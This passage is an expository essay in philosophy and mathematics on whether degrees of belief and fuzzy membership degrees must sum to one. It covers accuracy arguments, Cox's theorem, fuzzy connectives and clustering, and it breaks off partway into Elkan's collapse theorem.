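A diagram with credence in rain on one axis and credence in no rain on the other shows why this works. The truth lies at one of two corners, (1, 0) or (0, 1), and the line between them contains exactly the pairs that sum to one. Anna is at (0.4, 0.4), below the line, and the nearest point on it is (0.5, 0.5). By Pythagoras's theorem, her squared distance from either corner is her squared distance from (0.5, 0.5), which is 0.02, plus the squared distance from there to the corner, which is 0.50. Moving to (0.5, 0.5) therefore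 reduces her squared distance from the truth by 0.02, whichever corner is the true one. Someone already on the line can't make such a move, because getting closer to one corner means getting further from the other.

The sum of credences *x* and *y* in a statement and its negation differs from 1 by *x* + *y* − 1, and subtracting half of this difference from each credence gives the nearest additive pair. In Joyce's example, a person with credences of 0.6 and 0.2 should move to 0.7 and 0.3. De Finetti proved the mathematical result behind this for any finite set of statements, and he and Savage had used it to set penalties in a game for money. Joyce replaced the player who wants to keep as much money as possible with a believer who wants to be as accurate as possible.

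### The choice of error measure

Inaccuracy can also be measured without squaring the errors. If we add the plain differences instead, Anna scores 0.6 + 0.4 = 1. Credences of 0.5 and 0.5 also score 1, so hers are no worse. If we add the square roots of the differences, 0.5 and 0.5 score about 1.41, while 0 and 0 score 1 whether or not it rains. By this measure, an additive pair is less accurate than a pair that sums to zero.

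In *Circularity in the Scoring Rule Vindication of Probabilities*, Norton examines the family of inaccuracy measures that raise the error to some power. For a statement and its negation, any power above 1 favours pairs of credences that sum to one. With three or more exclusive and exhaustive outcomes, only squaring the error favours credences that sum to one. The table shows the credences with the lowest inaccuracy among those that treat all outcomes alike.

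| Power of the error | Best equal credence, two outcomes | Best equal credence, three outcomes | Sum for three outcomes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 0.5 | 0.20 | 0.60 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0.33 | 1 |
| 3 | 0.5 | 0.41 | 1.24 |
| 4 | 0.5 | 0.44 | 1.33 |

Even with a power of 2.01 instead of 2, the result fails slightly. Norton concludes that accuracy contributes very little to the argument, and that the argument's defenders have chosen the measure that gives the answer they wanted. One of Joyce's 1998 conditions on measures, a kind of symmetry, rules out every power except the square, but Norton finds no independent reason for it.

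The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Utility Arguments for Epistemic Norms* gives a stronger theorem, which extends the argument from squared errors to every continuous measure of inaccuracy that is "strictly proper". A measure is strictly proper if anyone whose credences are probabilities expects their own credences to be the most accurate. Suppose a person has credence 0.6 that a coin will land heads. With squared errors, the expected inaccuracy of a credence *x* in heads is 0.6(1 − *x*)² + 0.4*x*², which is lowest when *x* is 0.6. With unsquared errors, the person expects an error of 0.48 if they keep their credence at 0.6, but only 0.40 if they raise it to 1. Using that measure would give people a reason to become certain without any new evidence.

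Norton replies that strict propriety was designed for probabilities. Meteorologists and statisticians wanted scores that would lead forecasters to report their real probabilities, so it made sense to assume that forecasters had them. The same scores encourage people whose credences aren't additive to misreport them. If Anna weighs the two possible penalties by her credences of 0.4 and 0.4, she expects to do best by announcing 0.5 and 0.5.

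In 2009 Joyce defended strict propriety without mentioning credences like Anna's. He argued that for any probabilities, there is some evidence to which they are the only right response. Someone who knows that a die is fair, for example, should have credence 1/6 in each face. A measure by which other credences looked at least as good would therefore be wrong. Norton asks why only probabilities should be protected in this way. If we also insisted that no measure may count against credences of 0.4 and 0.4, the argument would fail.

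The charge of circularity seems too strong here. The premises of any valid argument contain its conclusion in some sense, but the argument is circular only if a person couldn't accept them without already accepting the conclusion. Joyce's premise is that additive credences are sometimes right, as with a fair die, and his conclusion is that non-additive ones are never right. Many people who use belief functions or other non-additive measures would accept the premise and reject the conclusion. But Norton has shown that they can't safely grant the premise, because together with the other premises it commits them to additivity everywhere.

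Other objections do not dispute the measure of accuracy. Kenny Easwaran and Branden Fitelson imagine a person who knows only that a trick coin has a 0.7 chance of landing heads, and who has credence 0.7 in heads and 0.6 in tails. Every pair of credences that is certain to be more accurate, by squared error, gives heads a credence other than 0.7, so adopting one would mean departing from the only chance the person knows. A defender can reply that a 0.7 chance of heads is also evidence for a 0.3 chance of tails, so 0.6 was never a good match for the evidence. This reply is plausible for coins, but it assumes that chances are additive and that credences should follow them.

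The comparison also requires that a person's credences have no influence on the facts. Suppose a mind-reader controls whether A is true, and makes it true if someone has credence 0.8 in A and 0.1 in "not A". That person's inaccuracy is only 0.05. Credences of 0.85 and 0.15 would be more accurate if A stayed true, but the mind-reader would then make A false. Joyce and Pettigrew both accept that non-additive credences are rational in such a case. This exception doesn't apply to tomorrow's rain, which doesn't depend on what Anna believes.

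### Lindley's rescaling

The British statistician Dennis Lindley had considered other error measures in *Scoring Rules and the Inevitability of Probability* (1982). In his setup, people express their uncertainty with numbers on any scale they like, and the numbers are scored once the truth is known. The score for a statement depends only on the number and on whether the statement is true, it changes smoothly with the number, and the scores for several statements are added together. People avoid any set of numbers if another set would score better whatever the truth. Lindley proved that, except for some degenerate scores, a fixed formula then converts their numbers into probabilities.

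For a statement and its negation, the reasoning is short. Suppose that Anna considers changing both of her numbers slightly. Each change lowers the penalty in one case and raises it in the other. Unless the two numbers balance these effects in the same proportion, some combination of small changes lowers the total in both cases. Let *f*′ and *g*′ be the rates at which the penalty changes with the number *x* when the statement is true and when it is false. The balance holds exactly when the values of

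*g*′(*x*) / (*g*′(*x*) − *f*′(*x*))

for the statement and its negation sum to one. With squared errors, this expression is just *x*. With fourth powers, it is *x*³ / (*x*³ + (1 − *x*)³).

One of Norton's examples has 28 exclusive and exhaustive outcomes and penalizes each error by its fourth power. The best equal credence is 1/4, so the 28 credences sum to 7. Lindley's formula turns each 1/4 into 1/28, and these sum to one. The original credences are therefore probabilities on a different scale, much as 212°F and 100°C are the same temperature. The conversion works only for powers above 1. At power 1 the formula converts every credence into 1/2, and below 1 it gives higher credences lower probabilities.

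Lindley's result assumes that scores for separate statements add up. Norton questions the same assumption in later work by Pettigrew. Five errors of 0.1 have the same sum as four errors of 0.01 and one of 0.46, but someone might reasonably think a single large error is worse than five small ones, or better. The result also applies only to people who offer their numbers for scoring. The certainty scale for the paint chip of unknown origin gives "red" and "orange" 0 each, which under squared error scores worse than 0.5 each, whatever the colour. Such a 0 expresses ignorance, and Norton objects to reading it as a probability.

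### Cox's theorem

The American physicist Richard Cox had reached a similar conclusion without scores or bets, in *Probability, Frequency and Reasonable Expectation* (1946). Cox asked what a numerical scale of plausibility must be like if it is to respect logic, and made these assumptions:

1. The plausibility of a statement, given some information, is a single real number, and logically equivalent statements have the same plausibility.
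2. The plausibility of "not A" depends only on the plausibility of A.
3. The plausibility of "A and B" depends only on the plausibility of A and the plausibility of B given A.
4. Both of these dependences are smooth.

None of these assumptions involves addition. If *F* is the function in the third assumption, which gives the rule for "and", then *F*(*F*(*x*, *y*), *z*) = *F*(*x*, *F*(*y*, *z*)), because "A and B and C" is the same statement whether we first combine A with B or B with C. Multiplication satisfies this equation, and Cox showed that every suitable solution becomes multiplication once we rescale the numbers. The rule for "not" must be consistent with the rule for "and", and it must return the original number when applied twice, because "not not A" is equivalent to A. These conditions imply that, for some positive number *m*, the *m*th powers of the plausibilities of A and "not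 A" sum to one.

Choosing *m* = 1 is a convention. With *m* = 2, the two sides of a fair coin would each have plausibility 0.71, with a sum of 1.41, and nothing about the coin would be different. If we take the *m*th powers as our numbers and write them as P, the rules for "and" and "not" yield additivity. Let A and B be exclusive. "A or B" is false exactly when "not A and not B" is true, so

P(A or B) = 1 − P(not A) × P(not B given not A)

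= 1 − P(not A) × (1 − P(B given not A))

= P(A) + P(not A and B)

= P(A) + P(B).

The last step holds because B can occur only when A does not, which makes "not A and B" the same event as B.

In *A Counterexample to Theorems of Cox and Fine* (1999), the computer scientist Joseph Halpern exposed a gap in the proof by constructing a measure on twelve outcomes that meets Cox's conditions but cannot be rescaled into a probability. Cox's equation for *F* has to hold only for plausibilities that some statements have. Twelve outcomes yield finitely many statements, so the equation applies to finitely many triples of numbers, and *F* can differ from multiplication between them. The theorem holds if we also assume that the plausibilities come arbitrarily close to every possible combination of values, but no finite set of outcomes can satisfy this assumption.

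A common reply is that the rules for combining plausibilities should be the same for every problem. Someone reasoning about twelve outcomes could also consider unrelated coin tosses, and enough tosses would supply the missing combinations. This is reasonable if Cox is describing a general method of reasoning, but it is an extra assumption. Someone with a single finite problem may ask why unrelated possibilities should restrict the answer.

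The assumption about "not" can also be disputed. On the certainty scale for the unexplained chip, "red" and the impossible event both have the value 0, but "not red" has the value 0 while the opposite of the impossible event has the value 1. The certainty of a statement therefore does not determine the certainty of its negation. A theory that describes ignorance with two numbers rejects Cox's first assumption as well. If the assumptions hold and the set of statements is rich enough, the theorem establishes that every scale of plausibility can be converted into a probability. It does not give someone who uses a different kind of scale a reason to accept the assumptions.

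In *The Philosophical Significance of Cox's Theorem* (2004), the philosopher Mark Colyvan objects that Cox's proof relies on classical logic, for example in treating "not not A" as equivalent to A. Some philosophers hold that classical logic fails for certain subjects, such as vague statements, so the theorem can't show that probability is the only coherent way to represent uncertainty about every subject. The objection doesn't affect the theorem's use for beliefs about whether it will rain tomorrow.

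The betting argument depends on logic in the same way. Hájek reports Brian Weatherson's proposal that a bet pays only when someone verifies the outcome, so the right logic for bets is intuitionistic logic, which lacks excluded middle. Anna could then sell both of her tickets for 80p without a sure loss, because neither ticket would pay if nobody ever verified either statement.

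## How fuzzy sets treat a category and its complement

Vague words are the usual examples of where classical logic might fail. Zadeh's theory assigns numbers to "not red", "red or not red" and "red and not red" for a chip between red and orange, so we can check which steps still work in the proof that the probabilities of an event and its complement sum to one.

### Zadeh's rules for "not", "or" and "and"

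Zadeh extends the three operations on ordinary sets to fuzzy sets. If an object belongs to A to degree *x* and to B to degree *y*, it belongs

- to "not A" to degree 1 − *x*,
- to "A or B" to the larger of the two degrees, max(*x*, *y*),
- to "A and B" to the smaller of the two degrees, min(*x*, *y*).

A chip that is red to degree 0.6 is "not red" to degree 0.4. "Red or not red" then has degree 0.6, and "red and not red" has degree 0.4. The law of excluded middle requires the first to have degree 1, and the law of non-contradiction requires the second to have degree 0, so both laws fail. They are furthest from holding when the chip is red to degree 0.5, because both compounds then have degree 0.5. Both laws hold when the chip is red to degree 1 or 0.

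The maximum and minimum follow from how Zadeh defines containment: A is contained in B if no object has a higher degree in A than in B. The smallest fuzzy set that contains both A and B then gives each object the larger of its two degrees, and the largest fuzzy set contained in both gives it the smaller. Many familiar laws still hold. For example, "not (red or orange)" has the same degree as "not red and not orange". If an object is red to degree 0.6 and orange to degree 0.7, the first has degree 1 − 0.7 = 0.3 and the second has degree min(0.4, 0.3) = 0.3.

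Zadeh also compares degrees to the mesh sizes of sieves. Suppose the sieve for "red" has holes of 0.6 mm and the sieve for "not red" has holes of 0.4 mm. Grains of up to 0.6 mm get through if the sieves are side by side, and grains of up to 0.4 mm get through if one is above the other, so a 1 mm grain doesn't get through in either arrangement.

In fuzzy set theory, "A or not A" need not have degree 1. People sometimes describe this as a failure of the sum-to-one rule, but Zadeh's definition of "not" guarantees that the degrees of "A" and "not A" sum to one, as 0.6 and 0.4 do here. In probability theory, each rule implies the other because an event and its complement are exclusive. "Red" and "not red" overlap to degree 0.4 at the borderline chip, so adding their degrees counts the overlap twice. Subtracting it once leaves 0.6, the degree of "red or not red".

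A degree can be interpreted as the proportion of people who accept a statement. Suppose ten people look at the chip, and six accept "red" while four accept "not red". If each person accepts exactly one statement, everyone accepts at least one and nobody accepts both, so the proportions are probabilities and both classical laws hold. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a model by Lawry that gives each person a fixed level of scepticism and yields Zadeh's rules instead. In our example, the six least sceptical people would accept "red", and the four least sceptical would also accept "not red". Four people would then accept both statements, six would accept at least one, and four would accept neither.

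So either set of rules can apply to the same 0.6 and 0.4, depending on how individual voters treat the chip. Zadeh's rules apply only if some voters accept both a statement and its negation while others reject both. Experiments are needed to find out whether ordinary speakers talk about borderline cases this way.

### Other rules for "and" and "or"

Logicians have studied many functions for "and" besides the minimum. They usually require that the order and grouping of the statements make no difference, that raising the degree of a part never lowers the degree of the whole, and that adding a fully true statement changes nothing. A function that meets these requirements is called a t-norm. The minimum is one, and so are the product *xy* and max(0, *x* + *y* − 1), which comes from Łukasiewicz's logic with infinitely many truth values. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia, every continuous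 t-norm is built from these three.

Each "and" also determines an "or", if we take "A or B" to mean "not (not A and not B)" and keep 1 − *x* for "not". The product, for instance, gives 1 − (1 − *x*)(1 − *y*) = *x* + *y* − *xy*. Zadeh mentioned this rule in a footnote to his 1965 paper. The table applies the three pairs of "and" and "or" to the chip that is red to degree 0.6.

| Rules | "A and B" | "A or B" | "Red and not red" | "Red or not red" | "Red or red" |
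|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zadeh | min(*x*, *y*) | max(*x*, *y*) | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Product | *xy* | *x* + *y* − *xy* | 0.24 | 0.76 | 0.84 |
| Łukasiewicz (strong) | max(0, *x* + *y* − 1) | min(1, *x* + *y*) | 0 | 1 | 1 |

The product rules satisfy neither law. Łukasiewicz's rules, known as the strong "and" and the strong "or", satisfy both, because *x* and 1 − *x* add up to 1. With these rules, the proof for an event and its complement also works for "red" and "not red", because they are exhaustive and exclusive, and their degrees add up to the degree of their union.

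The drawback is that repeating a statement changes its degree. If a chip is red to degree 0.6, "red or red" is fully true of it, and "red and red" has degree 0.2. The result for "or" is hard to accept as an account of the ordinary word. The strong "and" is easier to defend, since relying on a partly true hypothesis twice may be worse than relying on it once. If an argument uses a premise of degree 0.9 twice, the strong "and" gives the combination degree 0.8, and after ten uses it gives 0. The minimum would leave it at 0.9 however often the argument used the premise.

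Łukasiewicz's logic also contains the maximum and minimum, so it has two kinds of "or". With the maximum, "red or not red" again has degree 0.6. The Stanford Encyclopedia reports that excluded middle, with the maximum as "or", fails in every logic based on a t-norm. A general theorem shows that no choice of connectives for intermediate degrees can keep all the classical laws.

All three pairs in the table satisfy inclusion-exclusion, the rule that the values of "A or B" and "A and B" have the same sum as the values of A and B. Under Zadeh's rules, "or" takes the larger of *x* and *y* and "and" takes the smaller, so the total is *x* + *y*. For the product rules, the two *xy* terms cancel. For Łukasiewicz's rules, if *x* + *y* is at most 1, "and" has degree 0 and "or" has degree *x* + *y*. Otherwise, "and" has degree *x* + *y* − 1 and "or" has degree 1. The total is *x* + *y* either way. Mixing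 the pairs can break the rule. For example, the minimum and the strong "or" together give "red and not red" 0.4 and "red or not red" 1, a total of 1.4 rather than 1.

By inclusion-exclusion, if "A and B" has degree 0, the degree of "A or B" must be the sum of the degrees of A and B, as additivity requires for exclusive events. These fuzzy rules therefore do not contradict additivity. Under Zadeh's rules or the product rules, a vague category and its complement are not exclusive, so additivity does not apply to them.

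Whether the degrees of "red" and "not red" sum to one depends on the rule for "not". Gödel logic, an extension of intuitionistic logic, keeps the minimum for "and" and the maximum for "or", but defines "not A" as "A implies a falsehood", where the falsehood has degree 0. An implication in this logic is fully true if its conclusion is at least as true as its premise, and otherwise has the degree of its conclusion. If a chip is red to any degree above 0, "not red" therefore has degree 0, so the two degrees for our chip are 0.6 and 0, which sum to 0.6. Non-contradiction holds, because "red and not red" has degree 0, but "red or not red" has degree only 0.6. In Łukasiewicz's logic, an implication from *x* to *y* has degree min(1, 1 − *x* + *y*), so the same definition of "not" gives 1 − *x*, and the two degrees sum to one.

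### Why "red" and "orange" sum to more than one

The chip's degrees of 0.6 for "red" and 0.7 for "orange" sum to 1.3 because the two categories overlap. The probabilities of "at least one head" and "at least one tail" sum to 3/2 for much the same reason. Zadeh calls two fuzzy sets disjoint if their intersection is empty, meaning that every object has degree 0 in it. The visible chip has degree 0.6 in the intersection of "red" and "orange", so this one borderline object shows that they aren't disjoint.

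The size of the overlap depends on the rule for "and".

| Rules | "Red and orange" | "Red or orange" | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zadeh | 0.6 | 0.7 | 1.3 |
| Product | 0.42 | 0.88 | 1.3 |
| Łukasiewicz (strong) | 0.3 | 1 | 1.3 |

Bezdek and Harris (1978) note in *Fuzzy Partitions and Relations* that, for any two degrees, Łukasiewicz's "and" never exceeds the product, and the product never exceeds the minimum. For "red and orange", the minimum matches the forecaster's highest possible probability of rain on both days, the product matches the probability if the days are independent, and Łukasiewicz's value matches the lowest possible probability. But the forecaster has to find out how the two days are related, whereas a fuzzy rule for "and" applies one formula to every pair of statements, however their meanings are related.

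Someone may object that "orange" and "red" do exclude each other, because orange things are not red. In Zadeh's terms, "orange" would then be contained in "not red", so the chip's degree in "orange" could be at most 0.4, its degree in "not red". Anyone who holds this view should therefore reject the original 0.7. The definition of a fuzzy set does not determine whether the English words work that way.

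### Fuzzy partitions

People who design a set of categories can choose membership functions so that the degrees always sum to one. In *An Analysis of Ruspini Partitions in Gödel Logic*, Codara, D'Antona and Marra (2014) call a finite list of fuzzy sets a Ruspini partition if every point's degrees in them sum to 1. The idea is usually named after Enrique Ruspini, who used it in a 1969 paper on clustering. Topologists had long studied the same kind of object under the name "partition of unity".

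Temperature is a typical application. Suppose "low" falls steadily from 1 at 0°C to 0 at 15°C. "Medium" rises from 0 to 1 over the same range and falls back to 0 at 30°C, while "high" rises from 0 at 15°C to 1 at 30°C. A temperature of 10°C is low to degree 1/3 and medium to degree 2/3. A temperature of 21°C is medium to degree 0.6 and high to degree 0.4. Zadeh's "and" takes the smaller degree, so 21°C is both medium and high to degree 0.4. The categories are therefore not exclusive, even though their degrees sum to one.

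Codara and colleagues treat the requirement that the degrees sum to one as an extra axiom about temperature, added to those of the logic. Gödel logic can express this axiom only approximately, because whether a formula is fully true depends only on the order of the degrees and on which of them equal 0 or 1. For example, exactly the same formulas are fully true of the pair 1/3 and 2/3, which sums to one, and the pair 0.4 and 0.7, which does not. Codara, D'Antona and Marra (2012) point out in *The logical content of triangular bases of fuzzy sets* that Łukasiewicz's logic can state the axiom exactly because it can express addition.

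With the strong connectives, a Ruspini partition resembles an ordinary partition. Any two of its categories are exclusive, because their degrees sum to at most 1, and all the categories together are exhaustive. But three or more categories can meet both conditions without forming a Ruspini partition. Suppose an object belongs to each of A, B and C to degree 0.5. By the strong "and", any two of these are exclusive, since 0.5 + 0.5 − 1 = 0, and by the strong "or" the three are exhaustive, but their degrees sum to 1.5. The proof for ordinary partitions used the fact that if C has nothing in common with A or with B, it has nothing in common with "A or B". That fails here, because "A or B" has degree 1, so "(A or B) and C" has degree 0.5.

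Forcing the degrees to sum to one can distort them when the words already have a meaning. Dividing the chip's degrees of 0.6 for "red" and 0.7 for "orange" by their total gives 0.46 and 0.54. Adding "brown" to the list, with an original degree of 0.2, raises the total to 1.5 and lowers the rescaled degree of "red" to 0.40, even though neither the chip nor the meaning of "red" has changed. The rescaled number measures the share "red" has among the listed words rather than how well "red" fits the chip.

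### Clusters and stray points

The difference between a share and a fit matters in cluster analysis, the search for groups in unlabelled data. In the fuzzy partitions that Bezdek and Harris study, each data point has a degree of membership in every cluster, and its degrees sum to one. A point that resembles two groups can then belong partly to both. *fclust*, an article about a fuzzy clustering software package, illustrates this with the "butterfly" problem, in which one point shares the features of two groups and should belong equally to both.

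The best-known method is fuzzy c-means, where *c* is the number of clusters. The program starts with provisional centres for the clusters and gives each point a higher degree in the clusters whose centres are nearer. It then moves each centre to a weighted average of the points, with more weight for points that have a higher degree in that cluster. It repeats both steps until little changes. The aim is to make the squared distances between points and centres, weighted in the same way, as small as possible in total. In the most common version with two clusters, a point at distances *d*₁ and *d*₂ from the two centres has degree

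*d*₂² / (*d*₁² + *d*₂²)

in the first cluster, and the rest of its membership goes to the second.

Suppose the centres are 2 units apart. A point midway between them is 1 unit from each, so it gets 0.5 in both clusters. A stray point, perhaps a measurement error, that lies 100 units from that midpoint at a right angle to the line between the centres is also equally far from both, so it gets the same degrees. If the stray point instead lies 100 units from the midpoint along the line through the centres, its distances are 99 and 101, and it gets 0.51 and 0.49. The formula depends only on the ratio of the distances, so the degrees don't show whether a point is far from both centres. Because the stray point's degrees must sum to one, it keeps some influence on where the centres go.

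In *Possibilistic clustering for shape recognition*, Keller and Krishnapuram (1993) argue that the degrees don't match the intuitive idea of belonging to a group and that the algorithms have considerable trouble with noisy data. In *A possibilistic approach to clustering* (1993), the same researchers therefore drop the requirement that the degrees sum to one. Without it, the weighted total of squared distances that the method minimises is smallest when every degree is 0, so they needed to minimise a new quantity that also penalises low degrees.

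In the possibilistic method, a point's degree in a cluster depends only on its distance *d* from that cluster's centre. A common formula is 1 / (1 + *d*²/*η*), where *η* is the squared distance at which the degree falls to one half. If the degree falls to one half at 2 units, *η* is 4, and the point midway between the centres gets 0.8 in each cluster, a total of 1.6. The stray point at a right angle gets about 0.0004 in each. Krishnapuram and Keller interpret these degrees as the compatibility of a point with a typical member of the class.

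Dropping the sum-to-one rule can also cause problems, because two cluster centres can then settle on the same dense group and miss another one. The rule helps to keep centres apart, since a point's higher degree in one cluster leaves less for the others. It therefore suits tasks that divide every point among the clusters, but does harm when some points belong to none of them.

### Bezdek's two bottles

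Degrees of membership can thus sum to one without being probabilities. James Bezdek, who developed fuzzy c-means, gives a well-known illustration in his editorial *Fuzzy Models* (1993). A traveller who has spent a week in the desert without a drink finds two bottles and has to choose one to drink from. The label on bottle A gives its contents a membership of 0.91 in the fuzzy set of drinkable liquids, while the label on bottle B gives a probability of 0.91 that its contents are drinkable.

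Bezdek expects most people to choose bottle A. Its membership of 0.91 means that the liquid is fairly similar to pure water, so it might be swamp water but not hydrochloric acid. Bottle B's probability of 0.91 means that about nine in ten such bottles would be drinkable, while the rest might be deadly. If both values were 0.5, the preference might reverse, because B would offer an even chance of a good drink, while the liquid in A would presumably be unfit to drink.

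New information also affects the two labels differently. In Bezdek's story, the traveller examines the bottles and finds beer in A and hydrochloric acid in B. The beer still has a membership of 0.91, but the probability for B drops to 0.

"Not drinkable" gets 0.09 for both bottles, so the sum-to-one rule doesn't distinguish them. The bottles differ on "drinkable or not drinkable", which has probability 1 for bottle B but degree 0.91 for bottle A under Zadeh's rules.

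How far the label on bottle A can be trusted depends on the membership function behind it. Bezdek stresses that a fuzzy set has no unique membership function, so someone has to choose one to suit the purpose. A function based on taste and clarity might give a high degree of membership to clear water containing a little tasteless poison. Bezdek's argument sets this possibility aside by assuming that whoever wrote the label was not malicious.

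The comparison is also uneven because whoever labelled bottle A must have known what was in it, while the label on B expresses uncertainty about the contents. In a reply to the editorial, Woodall and Davis (1994) argue that probability can be used much more like Bezdek's membership, which weakens the case for fuzzy sets. An example is the probability that a randomly chosen person, shown the liquid, would call it drinkable. If 91% of people would call beer drinkable, this probability stays at 0.91 after the traveller has looked inside the bottle, because the remaining uncertainty is about who will answer.

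## Why excluded middle and truth-functionality cannot both be kept

Zadeh's rules give "drinkable or not drinkable" a degree of only 0.91 for Bezdek's bottle A. Łukasiewicz's strong "or" raises this to 1, but it also makes "drinkable or drinkable" fully true. More generally, suppose that "not A" has the value 1 − *x* when A has the value *x*, that "A or A" always has the same value as A, and that the value of an "or" statement depends only on the values of its parts. Excluded middle can then hold only for statements with the value 0 or 1.

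### The proof

Let A and "not A" both have the value 0.5. "A or A" must also have the value 0.5, and by excluded middle "A or not A" must have the value 1. But both compounds join two statements with the value 0.5, so a truth-functional "or" has to give them the same value.

For values other than 0.5, the proof also assumes that raising the value of a part never lowers the value of the whole. Suppose the chip is red to degree 0.6 and not red to degree 0.4. Excluded middle requires "or" to give 1 for 0.6 and 0.4. Raising the 0.4 to 0.6 can't lower the result, so 0.6 and 0.6 must also give 1. But "red or red" combines 0.6 with 0.6, and its value should be 0.6. The same reasoning rules out every value strictly between 0 and 1.

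A biased coin shows why the extra assumption matters. If heads has probability 0.6, the four events "impossible", "tails", "heads" and "certain" have probabilities 0, 0.4, 0.6 and 1. Each number belongs to only one event, so we could write a table that gives the probability of every "or" statement from the probabilities of its parts. This table breaks the assumption, since it gives 1 for 0.6 and 0.4 but only 0.6 for 0.6 and 0.6. It also fails once there is a second coin with the same bias, because two statements that both join 0.6 with 0.4 can then have different probabilities. "The first coin lands heads or the first coin lands tails" has probability 1, but if the coins are independent, "the first coin lands heads or the second coin lands tails" has probability 0.6 + 0.4 − 0.24 = 0.76.

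Probability avoids the contradiction because it isn't truth-functional. Zadeh's rules avoid it by giving up excluded middle, and Łukasiewicz's strong connectives avoid it by letting "A or A" differ in value from A. Another option is to redefine "not" so that "not A" is fully true whenever A is less than fully true. The maximum then gives "A or not A" the value 1, but a chip that is red to degree 0.6 is also "red and not red" to degree 0.6, which is worse than the 0.4 under Zadeh's rules.

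### What probability and fuzzy logic have in common

Gaines (1978), in *Fuzzy and Probability Uncertainty Logics*, starts from axioms that probability and fuzzy logic both satisfy and identifies what each adds. The common base is a lattice, here a collection of statements that we can join with "and" and "or". The order and grouping of the statements make no difference, repeating a statement changes nothing, and "A or (A and B)" is equivalent to A. One statement in the collection is always true and one is always false. Gaines also assumes the distributive law, by which "A and (B or C)" is equivalent to "(A and B) or (A and C)".

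Each statement A has a value *v*(A) between 0 and 1, and the values follow four rules:

- The always-false statement has the value 0 and the always-true statement has the value 1.
- If B is equivalent to "A or C" for some C, then *v*(A) is at most *v*(B).
- *v*(A or B) + *v*(A and B) = *v*(A) + *v*(B), which is inclusion-exclusion.
- *v*(not A) = 1 − *v*(A).

Gaines gets the last rule from a definition of distance. The distance between A and B is *v*(A or B) − *v*(A and B), which for probabilities is the chance that exactly one of the two events occurs. The degree to which A implies B is 1 minus the distance between A and "A and B", and this works out as

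*v*(A implies B) = 1 − *v*(A) + *v*(A and B).

"Not A" means that A implies the always-false statement, so its value is 1 − *v*(A). For a fair die, "if the number is even, it is a six" has the value 1 − 1/2 + 1/6 = 2/3, which is the probability that the number is odd or a six. This differs from the conditional probability of a six given an even number, which is 1/3.

These rules leave open whether A and "not A" overlap. But inclusion-exclusion and the rule for "not" together imply that

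*v*(A or not A) + *v*(A and not A) = 1.

So in this system excluded middle holds exactly when non-contradiction does. Zadeh's values of 0.6 and 0.4 for the borderline chip satisfy the equation, as do 1 and 0 for a coin toss.

Adding excluded middle turns the common base into probability. "A and not A" then has the value 0. If A and B are exclusive, "A and B" also has the value 0, so inclusion-exclusion reduces to additivity. Gaines proves that the resulting logic is identical to Nicholas Rescher's probability logic.

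Gaines gets fuzzy logic by instead adding the axiom that, of any two statements, at least one fully implies the other. Suppose A fully implies B. Then the formula for implication gives *v*(A and B) = *v*(A), the smaller of the two values, and inclusion-exclusion gives *v*(A or B) = *v*(B), the larger. So "and" is always the minimum and "or" always the maximum, and the formula for implication becomes min(1, 1 − *v*(A) + *v*(B)), as in Łukasiewicz's logic.

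This axiom is hard to accept as a claim about ordinary implication. It makes "if the chip is not red, it is red" fully true, because 0.4 is less than 0.6. Gaines also derives the same logic more naturally, by assuming truth-functionality instead of the axiom. Under the rules of the common base, the value of "A and B" never exceeds the smaller of the values of A and B. If "and" is truth-functional and its value never falls when the value of a part rises, then combining 0.6 with 0.7 must give at least as much as combining 0.6 with 0.6, which gives 0.6. The result is therefore exactly 0.6. Gaines relies on a proof by Bellman and Giertz, which assumes continuous connectives.

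Gaines's result does not cover every fuzzy logic. If a chip is red to degree 0.6, the product rule gives "red and red" the value 0.36, which violates the common base's rule about repetition. Łukasiewicz's strong connectives violate it too. Gaines acknowledges that one can argue for dropping this rule, but considers that too wide a generalisation of "and" and "or".

Some reasoning that people associate with fuzzy logic needs only the common base. Gaines (1983), in *Precise past--fuzzy future*, applies it to the puzzle of the bald man. A man with no hair is bald, and one more hair never seems to make the difference, yet repeating this step leads to the conclusion that everyone is bald. The formula for implication guarantees that *v*(B) is at least *v*(A) − (1 − *v*(A implies B)). If each step has the value 0.9999, the guaranteed value of "bald" falls by 0.0001 with each hair. It is only 0.5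 after 5,000 hairs and zero after 10,000. This calculation is valid for both probabilities and degrees of truth, so it can't show which of them suits vague words.

### Ten people look at the chip

Gaines also interprets both logics in terms of a population. As in Lawry's model, a statement's value is the proportion of people who say yes to it.

If six out of ten people say yes to "red" and four say yes to "not red", anywhere from zero to four people could have said yes to both.

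| How people answer | Yes to both | Yes to at least one | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| The readiest to say yes to one are also the readiest to say yes to the other | 4 | 6 | 10 |
| Everyone answers the two questions oppositely | 0 | 10 | 10 |
| Two people say yes to both | 2 | 8 | 10 |

The pattern in the first row gives Zadeh's values for "red and not red" (0.4) and "red or not red" (0.6). Everyone judges the chip by the same criteria, but some people need less evidence than others to say yes. The strange axiom about implication makes sense here because it means only that everyone who says yes to "not red" also says yes to "red".

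The second row gives probabilities. The third row satisfies the common base but neither of the two additions.

Gaines notes that the wording of the question can affect which pattern appears. We might expect people to give opposite answers about "red" and "not red" when asked whether each is *true* of the chip, but someone asked whether each is a *reasonable* description could say yes to both.

Which row fits also depends on how people differ. The first row requires that the person readiest to say "red" also be the readiest to say "not red". Gaines cites research by the psychologist James Reason that links people's thresholds for yes-or-no decisions to personality, which would support this pattern. But people may differ in where they draw the line between red and orange. Someone who counts more shades as red would then count fewer as not red, and the answers would look more like the second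 row.

The minimum and maximum rules can apply without vagueness. On a fair die, "six" implies "even", so the probability of both is the smaller of 1/6 and 1/2. Gaines therefore suggests asking which statements imply others, which are independent and which are exclusive, rather than looking for one correct set of connectives.

One could also use a formula only for statements that have no component in common. If two coin tosses are independent, we can multiply the probabilities of "heads on the first" and "heads on the second", but not those of "heads on the first" and "tails on the first". Gaines calls such a system weakly truth-functional. It keeps excluded middle, but its users have to consider what the statements are about as well as their values.

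### Elkan's collapse theorem

In 1993 the computer scientist Charles Elkan presented the conflict as a defect of fuzzy logic. Bělohlávek and Klir (2007), in *On Elkan's theorems*, quote the claim that "a standard version of fuzzy logic collapses mathematically to two-valued logic". Elkan starts from Zadeh's rules and adds that logically equivalent statements have the same degree of truth. The argument then uses two statements that are equivalent in classical logic:

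- not (A and not B)
- B or (not A and not B)

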